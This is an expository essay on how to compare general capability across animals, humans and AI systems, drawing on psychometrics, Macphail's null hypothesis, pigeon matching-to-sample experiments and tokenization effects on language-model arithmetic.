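# Comparing General Capability Across Animals, Humans and AI Systems Without a Shared Scale

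## What a comparison on one scale requires

General capability is the supposed common ability behind performance on many different tasks. People appeal to it when they call a chimpanzee cleverer than a pigeon or describe an AI system as "human-level". Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, have tried for over a century to find a sound basis for such judgements. AI researchers faced the same problem once language models began to do well at tasks as varied as translation, programming and mathematics. Neither field has agreed on a unit of general capability.

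Kea, large parrots native to New Zealand, solve some problems by statistical inference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*. People and language models can do this too. Saying that one of the three has more general capability than the others could mean that it solves more problems, in which case somebody has to choose the problems. It could also mean that it has more of some inner quantity, in which case somebody has to show that all three have that quantity and that the test measures it in the same way in each.

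Animals, humans and AI systems are hard to compare on one scale because they are built differently. A mammal's cortex has layers, while a bird's pallium, the part of the forebrain that does comparable work, is arranged differently. A transformer network, the design behind most language models, is a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Systems this different can produce the same behaviour, so matching behaviour is weak evidence of a matching ability.

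It is not obvious what is being compared. One kea is a sample from a species. A language model might count as an individual or as a whole population of the characters it can play, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on which. The model's equipment also matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ability missing from a bare model may appear once engineers add a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts.

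### From a score to an ability

Psychologists call a quality that can't be observed directly, such as reasoning or memory, a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI models), uses intelligence as an example. If a benchmark has good construct validity for intelligence, a model that scores high on it is intelligent in some sense. Without that validity, the same score may have no bearing on intelligence. Sühr and colleagues imagine strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor might display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

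Evidence for construct validity comes from predictions that would probably fail if the test measured something else. For instance, people with diagnosed depression should score high on a test of negative emotion. AI benchmarks often have weaker evidence. Sühr and colleagues give the hypothetical example of "IntelliBench", whose makers argue that it measures intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. That correlation supports their claim only if the other benchmarks measure intelligence, and counts against it if they measure something else.

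Even a valid test measures competence, the underlying ability, only through performance, which is what a system does on that test. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction, which applies to speakers who know their grammar perfectly well and still stumble over long sentences. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons of people with machines should respect the distinction, and uses research on infants and apes as a model. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity. Yet when experimenters show them one object resting on a surface and another floating in mid-air, they stare longer at the floating one. They do have some grasp of gravity, but their poor control of their hands hides it when they handle toys.

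Making allowances can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, since their vocal tract can't explain Nim's failure. But the distinction can be abused, because a system's defenders can blame every failure on performance. A claim of hidden competence needs a test that reveals it, as the test with floating objects did.

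### Order, difference and ratio

Even if a test is valid and every test-taker performs at full ability, what one may do with the scores depends on the type of scale. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified scales on this basis in 1946, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* sets out his scheme.

An ordinal scale fixes only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but any other rising series of numbers would rank them equally well. An interval scale also fixes equal differences, so the rise from 10 to 20 °C is the same as the rise from 20 to 30 °C. Its zero is a convention, so ratios between its values are meaningless. The ratio of 60 °C to 30 °C is 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it has a true zero. On it the two temperatures are about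 333 and 303, so an object at the higher temperature is about a tenth hotter.

One can replace each value *x* on an ordinal scale with any increasing function of *x* without losing information. An interval scale allows only *ax* + *b*, and a ratio scale allows only *ax*, where *a* is positive.

Exam marks are a ratio scale when they count correct answers, but a much weaker scale when they measure ability. Suppose Ann answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and Ben answers 40, so Ann's mark is double Ben's. Now add 100 easy questions that both answer correctly. Ann has 180 out of 200 and Ben has 140, or 90 per cent against 70. Neither person's ability has changed, but Ann's mark is no longer double Ben's and the gap in percentage points has halved, so only their order is the same. Stevens's own table, which appears in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores under "ordinal" and standard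 scores, which give a mark's distance from the average, under "interval" with a question mark. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) argues that some scales fall between these two classes, so the classes may not be exhaustive.

"This model is twice as capable" needs a ratio scale, and "progress is speeding up" needs at least an interval scale. A test score alone supports neither claim, though that need not be permanent. People defined the metre and the degree by agreement, using reference points such as the freezing and boiling points of water. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) see no objection in principle to doing the same for cognitive abilities. But an agreed unit was only part of what made thermometers useful, because a thermometer also has to respond to heat in the same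 way in different substances, such as soup and bathwater.

### The same test in different groups

The corresponding condition for tests is measurement invariance: a test must relate to its construct in the same way in every group under comparison. Write *ξ* for the construct, *X* for the score, *g* for the group and *F* for the distribution of scores. The definition that Sühr and colleagues take from the psychometrician William Meredith is then

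$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every level of ability *y* and every group *g*. In words: among test-takers of equal ability, knowing which one is the parrot should not change the score one expects.

A simple model shows how scores can mislead when they relate to ability differently in different groups. Let the score be *X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*, where *ξ* is ability, *α* is the expected score at zero ability, *λ* is the number of marks each unit of ability adds, and *ε* is noise. Suppose that, on average, *X* is 10 + 5*ξ* for people and 30 + 5*ξ* for a language model that met similar questions in its training. A person of ability 12 then scores 70 on average, while a model of ability 10 scores 80 despite having less ability. Or suppose that *λ* is 5 for people and 2 for models. A gap of ten marks then represents two units of ability between two people but five between two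 models. Researchers can't detect either problem from total scores, so they estimate *α* and *λ* separately for each group from the answers to many items.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that invariance failed in several ways when Dorner and colleagues gave a human personality questionnaire to three language models in 2023. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 scale points, and their answers lacked the five-part structure found in human answers. A standard index of internal consistency could still be acceptable despite these failures. According to Sühr and colleagues, any such failure could mean either that the test is flawed or that the construct differs between the two groups, one of which may not have it at all.

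In tests of ability, researchers usually look for the failure one question at a time. Differential item functioning occurs when an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the Mantel-Haenszel procedure for detecting it, which compares only test-takers with the same total score. For example, 100 people and 100 chatbot runs might all score 30 out of 40, with 80 of the people and 50 of the chatbot runs succeeding on one item. The odds of success are then 4 to 1 for the people and 1 to 1 for the chatbots, an odds ratio of 4. To combine results from different total scores, the procedure first multiplies the people's successes by the chatbots' failures at each score and divides by the number of test-takers, which here gives 80 × 50 / 200 = 20. It does the same with the people's failures and the chatbots'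 successes, which gives 20 × 50 / 200 = 5. It then adds up each figure over all the total scores and divides the first sum by the second. With only one total score, as here, the result is 20 / 5 = 4, the same as the odds ratio. A result of 1 means that the item is equally hard for both groups once they are matched on total score.

Two groups' totals can differ without any bias, because one group may simply know more. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on the method, works through data in which the totals differ although no item is biased. A flagged item may also be fair, according to *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), because it may draw on a sub-ability in which the groups really do differ. Something similar seems to have happened with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing the safety of AI models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) used a single overall score and found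 13 items that functioned differently for OpenAI's models and Anthropic's. When the analysis scored three types of item separately, the same method found only one, which suggests that most of the apparent bias came from combining different types of item in one total.

The method's use in comparing humans with machines is more recent. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies it to human learners and six chatbots on a school chemistry test and a university entrance exam, so that subject experts can work out what the flagged questions have in common. Language models preserve much of the human ordering of questions from easy to hard, but *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) notes that the extent varies widely between subjects and tests, so there is reason to expect many flagged questions. The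 procedure matches test-takers on their total scores, which presumes that the total is a fair measure of ability in both groups. If every question favoured chatbots equally, no single question would stand out.

### Two tests and no agreed weights

Even if two tests of different abilities are both valid and invariant, their scores alone may not settle which system is more capable overall. For example, system A could score 90 on the first test and 40 on the second, while system B scores 40 on the first and 90 on the second.

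| Weight on test 1 | Weight on test 2 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 65 | 65 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 60 | 70 |

With weight *w* on the first test, A's total is 40 + 50*w* and B's is 90 − 50*w*, so A leads whenever *w* is above one half. The scores don't determine *w*. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the result then depends on the marking scheme. Squaring each mark on the first test and dividing by 100 keeps everyone in the same order, but changes A's 90 to 81 and B's 40 to 16. At equal weights, A now averages 60.5 and B 53. Rescaling the second test instead puts B ahead by the same margin. If the marks are only ordinal, both rescaled versions are as legitimate as the original.

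Real benchmarks contain weights like this that nobody chose on principle. Sühr and colleagues count 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions in MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A plain average over questions therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry. A model that lost the points for half of the chemistry questions and gained the points for a tenth of the law questions would score higher overall. Sühr and colleagues see no reason why law should be the better indicator of general intelligence.

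Ranking two systems requires no weights when one dominates the other, meaning it scores at least as well on every test and better on at least one. If system C scores 95 and 60, it beats A on both tests, so it stays ahead under any positive weights and any rescaling that preserves the order of scores on each test. C does not dominate B, which did better on the second test, so ranking those two requires weights. Dominance also doesn't show how large the lead is, and C would no longer dominate A if A beat it on a single new test.

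Dominance, where one system beats the other on every test, also becomes rarer as tests are added. If the results on ten tests were as unrelated as coin tosses, one of two systems would dominate the other about once in 512 comparisons. Dominance is more common than that in practice, especially between two versions of one model, because scores on different tests usually correlate to some degree. The statistical general factor summarises this correlation. When a person and a model are compared, even their order on one test may not hold on another. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks often rank AI models reliably, but they report that rankings stay consistent across tests only for models with the same training data, which a person and a model never share.

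### What "human-level" leaves open

Work on animals has exposed three further sources of error. Contextual variables, which are noncognitive features of the test situation such as hunger or the format of a prompt, can lower a score without reducing the ability. Anthropocentric tasks, which testers choose or score by what humans do well or how they do it, can miss abilities that take another form. Easily measured proxies for capability, such as brain size or the amount of computing used in training, can increase without a matching increase in capability.

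Claims that an AI system is "human-level" can have all three problems. If people get instructions and practice but the model gets neither, the test conditions account for part of the gap between them. If the tasks come from school and university exams, "human-level" describes performance only on what those exams test. If the evidence is a forecast from computing power, nobody has yet compared the system with a human.

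Comparing AI with humans also requires deciding which humans to test. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often take whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers. They cite GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the field averaged about 70 per cent and leading models scored 85 to 88 per cent. They also cite tests of AI agents in which the best systems reached only 50 to 70 per cent of human performance. Both "above human" and "below human" could therefore be accurate, depending on the tasks and the people sampled. Romero and colleagues prefer narrower questions, such as what level of logical reasoning 30 per cent of humans can reach, and whether AI reaches it.

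## When animals fail for reasons other than ability

The psychologist M. E. Bitterman compared fish with rats on a task called serial reversal learning. An animal first learns that one of two options, say a red target rather than a green one, brings food. Once it chooses well, the experimenter switches the food to the other option, and later keeps switching it back and forth. Rats make fewer mistakes from one reversal to the next. Bitterman's fish did not improve across reversals on either visual or spatial versions of the task.

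Bitterman (1965), in *The Evolution of Intelligence*, argued that animals from fish to monkeys differ in the kind of intelligence they have as well as the amount. But he also considered another explanation, that the test conditions suited the fish less well than the rats. He called such conditions contextual variables. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, quote his examples: the task's sensory and motor demands, the animal's hunger and the attractiveness of the reward. A fish has little reason to keep track of where the food is if it doesn't much want it.

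Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, reports that Bitterman later withdrew the claim that goldfish never improve. By then the contextual variable had become the basis of a much broader argument.

### The null hypothesis

In a 1982 book, Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, surveyed experiments on learning in vertebrates. He looked for differences in intelligence among nonhuman species that no contextual variable could explain, and found none. In 1985 and 1987 he recommended that psychologists adopt the null hypothesis, the default assumption that these species do not differ in intelligence. He denied both qualitative differences, in which one species has a mental mechanism that another lacks, and quantitative differences, in which both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently. He made an exception only for humans, whom he credited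 with a special capacity for acquiring language.

Macphail argued that only failures can reveal a difference in intellect between species, because a chimpanzee's success proves nothing about a pigeon that nobody has tested. If chimpanzees solve a problem and pigeons fail it, either pigeons lack the ability or some contextual variable held them back. Species are known to differ in eyesight, limbs and appetite, but whether they differ in intellect is the question at issue, so the experimenter can't assume that they do. Until somebody rules out the contextual explanations, the failure demonstrates nothing about intelligence. If the same is true of every failure on record, nobody has yet demonstrated a difference, and Macphail thought scientists should then keep the hypothesis of no difference.

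The last step is the weakest. H. B. Barlow, a Cambridge physiologist, pointed out in a commentary printed with the article that without an agreed scale of intelligence, nobody can say whether quantitative differences exist, only that they haven't been demonstrated. Macphail conceded that there was far too little evidence to adopt the hypothesis with confidence. The hypothesis is easier to defend as a rule about who has the burden of proof.

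An animal can do badly on a test because of the test conditions rather than a lack of ability. In 1981 Bond and colleagues tested pigeons in a radial maze, a central platform with arms leading off it and food at the end of each. An efficient animal visits each arm only once. The pigeons did worse than rats, and the experimenters blamed a poor memory for places. Macphail suspected the conditions, partly because ring doves, close relatives of pigeons, had done well in a modified maze. In 1985 Roberts and Van Veldhuizen made fairly minor changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as Bond's rats.

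Rats also did better when experimenters changed the test. *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans* (Zentall, 2021) describes experiments in which an animal chooses repeatedly between two objects, with food always under the same one, before moving on to a new pair. Its first choice in each pair is a guess, but its second can be correct if it has learnt to stick with an object that had food under it and switch away from one that didn't. After about 60 pairs, monkeys had improved from 65 to 98 per cent correct on the second choice. Rats reached only about 75 per cent on their second to tenth choices after 78 pairs. When other experimenters used smells instead of objects, rats improved much faster, at a rate that rivalled the monkeys'.

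### Pigeons, monkeys and the matching task

The matching-to-sample task tests whether an animal has a concept of sameness. A pigeon faces three keys in a row. The middle key shows a sample, such as a circle. One side key shows the same shape, and the other shows a different one, such as a vertical line. The pigeon gets grain for pecking the side key that matches the sample.

Colombo and Scarf describe three ways a pigeon can solve a matching task. It can memorise each whole display and which side to peck. It can memorise separate links, such as "after a circle, peck the circle" and "after a line, peck the line". Or it can apply the general rule of pecking whatever matches the sample. All three can earn a perfect score, but only the third requires a concept of sameness.

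Memorising displays is practical when there are few of them. Call the circle A and the line B, and write each display from left to right with the sample in the middle. There are four displays: AAB and BBA, where the left key is correct, and ABB and BAA, where the right key is. More generally, with *n* stimuli there are *n* possible samples, *n* − 1 possible wrong comparisons for each sample, and two sides on which the right one can appear. The number of displays is therefore

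$$2n(n-1)$$

which is 4 for two stimuli and 12 for three.

To find out which method an animal has used, experimenters give it a transfer test with new stimuli, where only the general rule, not memorised displays or links, will work from the first trial. Infant chimpanzees took 816 trials to reach about 85 per cent correct on the original task, and stayed at that level for their first 24 trials with new stimuli. Most results are less clear. If an animal needs 500 trials for the original task and 50 for the new one, most researchers would credit it with the rule, but Colombo and Scarf are less sure what they would say if it needed 100.

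When a test uses new stimuli, they must also look new to the animal. In one experiment, pigeons learnt to match red and green and then did reasonably well with yellow and blue. But pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red, and blue as similar to green, so the birds may have been reusing the responses they had learnt for red and green.

Early experiments of this kind found little convincing evidence that pigeons learn the rule, so monkeys seemed to have a concept that pigeons lacked. In 1997, A. A. Wright varied how many times a pigeon had to peck the sample before the comparisons appeared. Birds that had to peck once or not at all failed the transfer test. Birds that had to peck 10 times did about as well with new stimuli as with old ones, and birds that had to peck 20 times did equally well with both. When no pecks are required, all three stimuli appear together and nothing marks the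 middle one as the sample, so it is natural to treat the display as a single picture. A bird that has to peck 20 times spends time on the sample alone before the comparisons appear.

Colombo and two colleagues followed this recipe in 2003 and were surprised when their pigeons failed, even with 20 pecks. They had used two stimuli, whereas Wright had trained his birds with three. When the team trained another group with three stimuli and 20 pecks, transfer was very good. Their explanation was that a pigeon can memorize the 4 displays made from two stimuli, but the 12 made from three are hard enough to memorize that the rule is worth learning.

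Bodily and colleagues used many more stimuli in a 2008 experiment. According to *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, pigeons given a small set, such as 24 stimuli, memorised, while those given larger sets of up to 768 switched to a rule. If every combination could occur, 24 stimuli would give 1,104 displays and 768 would give more than a million. Oddly, three stimuli were enough in Colombo's laboratory, while 24 were too few in Bodily's. The number at which pigeons switch to a rule presumably depends on the rest of the procedure.

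Novelty is a contextual variable in the transfer test. Pigeons are wary of new things, and Zentall notes that new stimuli can disrupt their performance whether or not they know the rule. He describes an experiment that avoided this problem by using four familiar colours throughout. Some pigeons learnt to peck the colour that matched the sample, and others learnt to peck the one that didn't. The experimenters then replaced one of the two choices with another of these colours, one that the birds had never seen with that sample. Replacing the matching colour sharply reduced the second group's accuracy, while replacing the non-matching colour made little difference. If these birds had memorised which colour to peck after each sample, replacing the non-matching colour should have hurt their accuracy most. They had apparently been finding the match and avoiding it, which requires detecting sameness.

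Pigeons that had to peck 20 times and were trained on three stimuli transferred as well as monkeys that had to respond once and were trained on two. Both species transferred readily when the new pair was a colour and a shape, and both failed when it was two shapes. Colombo and Scarf take this as evidence that the apparent difference in kind between the species came from the procedure. The shared failure supports their view more than the shared success does, because species that solved the task in quite different ways would be less likely to fail on the same kind of pair.

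### Can a failure ever count?

If the right number of pecks can produce an ability that decades of tests had missed, perhaps any animal that fails a test would pass it under some untried condition. Bitterman asked whether anyone could ever rule this out, and Macphail agreed that there is no finite list of contextual variables. The null hypothesis then seems impossible to refute, which is a defect in a scientific hypothesis.

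Bitterman's remedy was systematic variation, which Macphail illustrates with hunger. If a species fails a problem with a food reward, the experimenter repeats the test at several levels of food deprivation. If the species fails at every level and another species succeeds across a wide range of levels, hunger is an unlikely explanation. The experimenter then moves on to the next variable. Researchers have rarely done this because it takes so long. Five variables with four settings each make 1,024 combinations.

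Varying one condition at a time takes fewer tests, but the pigeon experiments show how it can mislead. Suppose a researcher had begun with one peck and two stimuli. If the researcher had raised the pecks to 20, the pigeons would have failed, as Colombo's first group did. If the researcher had then gone back to one peck and raised the stimuli to three, they would have failed again, as Wright's birds did. The researcher would have varied both of the variables that matter and still wrongly concluded that pigeons can't learn the rule, because their ability to learn it shows only when both variables are changed together.

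Even so, systematic variation can produce evidence against the null hypothesis. When experimenters cut rats' reward from 256 food pellets to 16, the rats ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16, as if disappointed. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 did not slow down at all. Macphail observed that rats don't always show the effect either. They don't, for instance, when they run along an alley for sugar solution and the solution becomes weaker. Bitterman replied in a commentary that goldfish had failed to show the effect with pellets, live worms and liquid food, and with several kinds of response. Toads and turtles had behaved much like the goldfish, while monkeys, chimpanzees and marsupials had shown the effect. Macphail then suggested that goldfish might find it hard to distinguish rewards by their aftereffects, though he admitted that the range of rewards was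 a problem for this explanation. He had at least named a variable that somebody could test, whereas no experiment could have counted against an appeal to some unknown variable.

Colombo and Scarf add that some contextual variables are more plausible explanations for a failure than others. Few researchers would blame a small difference in the size of the stimuli, but an apparatus that prevents an animal from seeing them properly is a serious candidate. This makes the endless list of possible variables less worrying, but ranking them requires good judgement about other species, and before 1997 few people would have ranked pecks at the sample highly.

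Repeated failures can make it more likely that a species lacks an ability, but they never prove it. Suppose a species is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that it would fail half of all tests for contextual reasons if it had the ability and all of them if it didn't. One failure makes the odds 2 to 1 that the species lacks the ability. Three failures make them 8 to 1, provided that the contextual causes of failure are unrelated from test to test. If the same flaw runs through all the tests, further failures add no evidence beyond the first. Testing goldfish with a different food therefore adds more evidence than testing more goldfish with the same food.

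The calculation also needs a complete record of failures. Thomas (1987), in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, complained that Macphail asked for consistent reports of failure when journals were reluctant to publish them. One journal had rejected Thomas's own experiment, in which rats had to choose the odd one out of three objects or smells. Over 300 problems of five trials each, the rats did better than chance on the second trial of a new problem, but never on the first. Thomas argued that their success on the second trial ruled out problems with perception, movement or motivation as explanations for their failure on the first. The rats had learnt to remember which object had just been rewarded, but had not learnt about oddness.

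This is a clever design because each rat serves as its own control. Macphail had two answers. The first was that a contextual variable can affect one task and leave another alone. In a 1966 experiment, some pigeons chose between lit food trays and others between lit keys. The tray group made slightly more errors than the key group in first learning to tell red from green, but far fewer when the experimenters repeatedly reversed the colours. Macphail's second answer was that the rats may not have needed to use oddness, because a rat that remembers which object was rewarded can be right on four trials out of five. He proposed using each set of objects only once, so that only oddness would help. This is the same idea as training pigeons with more displays than they can easily memorise, and it would make a second failure by the rats much harder to explain away.

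### Evidence from birds, and a problem with dogs

Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue that research on birds has now refuted the claim that species do not differ in intelligence. If contextual variables explained every difference in performance, they reason, differences should grow with evolutionary distance, because a fair test is harder to design for two animals that have less in common. Yet great apes, parrots and the crow family perform similarly on several tasks that some of their closer relatives fail.

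In an invisible displacement task, the experimenter puts food in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the food there and then shows the animal the empty container. The animal has to infer that the food is behind the screen. Great apes, parrots and crows can do this, but lemurs and ring doves fail, although lemurs can follow food that moves between hiding places in plain view. Bastos and Taylor treat this visible version as a baseline. An animal that passes it wants the food and understands the basic procedure, so failure on the invisible version probably reflects a limit of its understanding.

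Dogs did badly on invisible displacement tests, in which food is moved while hidden in a container, and researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, explain that the container distracts dogs, which follow it instead of the food. They cite a 2014 study by Müller and colleagues, who found that using a container lowers dogs' scores even when the displacement is visible. A dog that has object permanence could therefore pass a baseline without a container and still fail the main test because of the container. Later studies using several independent measures suggest that dogs do have object permanence, but how well they can infer a movement they haven't seen is a separate question.

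A baseline rules out only the contextual variables that it shares with the main test. Apes, parrots and crows are also no longer the only animals known to succeed. *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks* reports success in another family of birds, and *Horses’ (Equus caballus) Ability to Solve Visible but Not Invisible Displacement Tasks* mentions dwarf goats that scored above chance in some experiments with hidden, moving objects. The argument from evolutionary distance also has a gap, because distantly related animals can still suit the same apparatus. Apes, parrots and crows all have good eyesight and a habit of handling objects, which may help when the test consists of a person moving food between cups.

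Comparisons between close relatives are more persuasive. Some members of the crow family hide food and have to find it again, while others don't. In one comparison that Bastos and Taylor describe, the two groups did about equally well on a task that depended on colour, but the food-hiders did better on one that depended on location. Low motivation or fear of the apparatus should have lowered scores on both tasks. Macphail could still say that some variable affected only the location task, but he would have to find one that affects the birds that don't hide food and not the ones that do.

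Bastos and Taylor also recommend studying how animals fail. For example, an animal might be shown two jars containing good tokens, which it can exchange for food, and worthless ones. The first jar has 100 good tokens and 50 worthless ones, and the second has 10 good and 40 worthless. An experimenter takes one token from each jar, hidden in a closed hand, and the animal chooses a hand. The token from the first jar is more likely to be good (two chances in three, against one in five), but that jar also contains more worthless tokens. In experiments of this type, capuchin monkeys seemed to avoid whichever jar had more worthless tokens, while kea and great apes compared the proportions. An animal that was confused or not hungry would probably choose at random, so a consistent error is better evidence than a low score about the method an animal used. But it doesn't show that the animal has no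 other method. Pigeons that memorise displays also make predictable errors, and changing their training is enough to make them use a rule.

They also suggest Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish evidence that animals performed at chance from a shortage of data. This would make failures more informative and perhaps easier to publish, but it would not explain them, because a dog that follows the container can also produce strong evidence of performance at chance.

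### Identical tests or adapted tests

Researchers comparing species can give them all the same test or adapt the test to each species. Bastos and Taylor consider the two options equally problematic, and the choice is just as difficult for anyone comparing people with language models.

The same procedure can be a different task for different species. One large study gave 36 species the same tests of self-control. In one test, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, watched the experimenter move it to another, and then had to resist searching the old place. New Caledonian crows did badly at first, but did about as well as great apes after they had practiced tracking human hands moving food. The original test had partly measured the crows' familiarity with hands. Some conditions can't be made identical even in principle. An experimenter can deprive a goldfish and a rat of food for the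 same number of hours, but Macphail thought it made no sense to ask whether they were then equally hungry.

Adapting the test removes some of this unfairness but makes the scores harder to compare. Apes had great difficulty getting food out of a tube with a trap in it when they had to push the food away from themselves with a tool, but they learnt much faster when they could pull it towards themselves. If one species pushes and another pulls, a difference in their scores could come from the species or from the version of the test. The crows' training with hands raises a similar doubt, because it also gave them practice at watching a hand hide food, which is part of the test.

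The choice matters less when testing whether a species has an ability at all. If pigeons match new stimuli after 20 pecks, and only a grasp of sameness would let them do so, then they grasp sameness, however much help they had. The choice matters a great deal when comparing how much of the ability different species have, because equal scores under unequal conditions don't imply equal ability.

*The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) introduces a collection of papers on Macphail's hypothesis. It reports that nearly all of them support his claim that there are no differences in kind, while most reject his claim that there are no differences in degree. Whether there are differences in degree depends largely on how they are measured. Pigeons and primates eventually reach the same level on a surprising number of tasks, but they often differ in how fast they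 learn or how widely they can apply what they have learnt.

Colombo and Scarf suggest that species differ in intelligence mainly in how much researchers must accommodate them before an ability appears, and they propose using this as a measure. Monkeys learn the matching rule under a wide range of conditions, while pigeons need 20 pecks and a third stimulus. They think this difference reflects how flexible an animal's behaviour is, and they regard the ability to cope with new situations as the hallmark of intelligence. The proposal usefully draws on information that researchers normally discard once they find a procedure that works.

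The accommodations animals need don't yet provide a scale, because nobody has said how to add 19 extra pecks to one extra stimulus. Some accommodations also aren't signs of inflexibility. Rats that learn quickly with smells and slowly with objects may need the change because of their eyesight. It can even be hard to say whether an animal has received an accommodation. Honeybees have learnt the matching rule in a Y-shaped maze and transferred it perfectly to new stimuli, and even from one sense to another, which no nonhuman primate has done. They needed no schedule of pecks, but they met the sample in the stem of the maze and the comparisons later, in the arms, so the maze separated the sample from the choice much as the 20 pecks did for pigeons.

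How much accommodation a species appears to need also depends on which test researchers started with. Pigeons appear to need a special procedure because the ordinary one already suits monkeys. If comparative psychology had begun with tests that used smells, rats would have set the standard, and monkeys might now appear to need special procedures.

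## When AI systems fail for reasons other than ability

AI tests have contextual variables too. A model's score can depend on how software splits a number into pieces, how a question is worded, or how much the model can carry over from one move of a game to the next. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of ignoring such causes and treating every failure as a lack of competence. They suspect that AI researchers often make this mistake. Researchers readily ask whether a successful model has only memorised the answers, but they seldom examine failures as closely.

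In a 2024 experiment, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked language models which was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences without asking the question. This comparison was often more accurate than the models' answers, so some models apparently tracked subject–verb agreement but were bad at answering questions about it.

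Millière and Rathkopf excuse a failure because of a feature of the test only if that feature lowers the score and is unrelated to the ability being tested. Having to answer questions about grammar meets both conditions when the test is meant to measure sensitivity to grammar. It would not meet the second if Hu and Frank had been testing whether a model could teach English.

### How the question reaches the model

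Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. The model treats each token as one symbol, so it doesn't receive the text letter by letter. Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early versions of Llama used one token per digit, while newer versions of Llama and OpenAI's recent open-weight models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

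These groups of three digits usually start from the left, which makes long sums awkward. The table shows a sum from *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) split from the left and from the right.

| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 207 991 3 | 8 492 079 913 |
| Second number | 487 727 848 2 | 4 877 278 482 |
| Sum | 133 693 583 95 | 13 369 358 395 |

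When digits are grouped in threes from the right, column addition works on whole groups. For example, 913 + 482 is 1,395, so the last group of the answer is 395 and 1 carries over. When digits are grouped from the left, no group in the answer comes from adding the two above it. Zheng and colleagues gave 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. It got 36.5 per cent right with its usual grouping and 70.2 per cent with groups from the right. They hadn't retrained the model, so whatever produced the extra 34 points was already in it.

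No single way of splitting text suits every test. When Zheng and colleagues gave the same model text one character at a time, its score on counting letters rose from 66.5 to 73.5 per cent, but its score on MMLU, the collection of exam questions, fell by 24 points.

Larger models have had similar trouble with longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from 2024 and 2025 on adding pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits each. GPT-5, whose tokenizer groups digits in threes, did better when the length was a multiple of three, which left no short group at the end. Its most common mistake was misalignment, adding the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned numbers, the shift was most often three places. For Gemini models, whose tokenizers split numbers into single digits, it was usually one.

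Tokenization doesn't explain every error. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were wrong carries next to columns that added up to 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues found that these errors behaved much like independent slips. If a model gets each such column wrong with probability *p*, it gets a sum containing *n* such columns right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 50-digit sum has about ten such columns on average, so a slip rate of 2 per cent would leave about 82 per cent of sums correct. Someone who had never learnt to carry would get nearly all of these sums wrong. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than models that read digits in groups, and that its tokenizer couldn't fully explain the difference.

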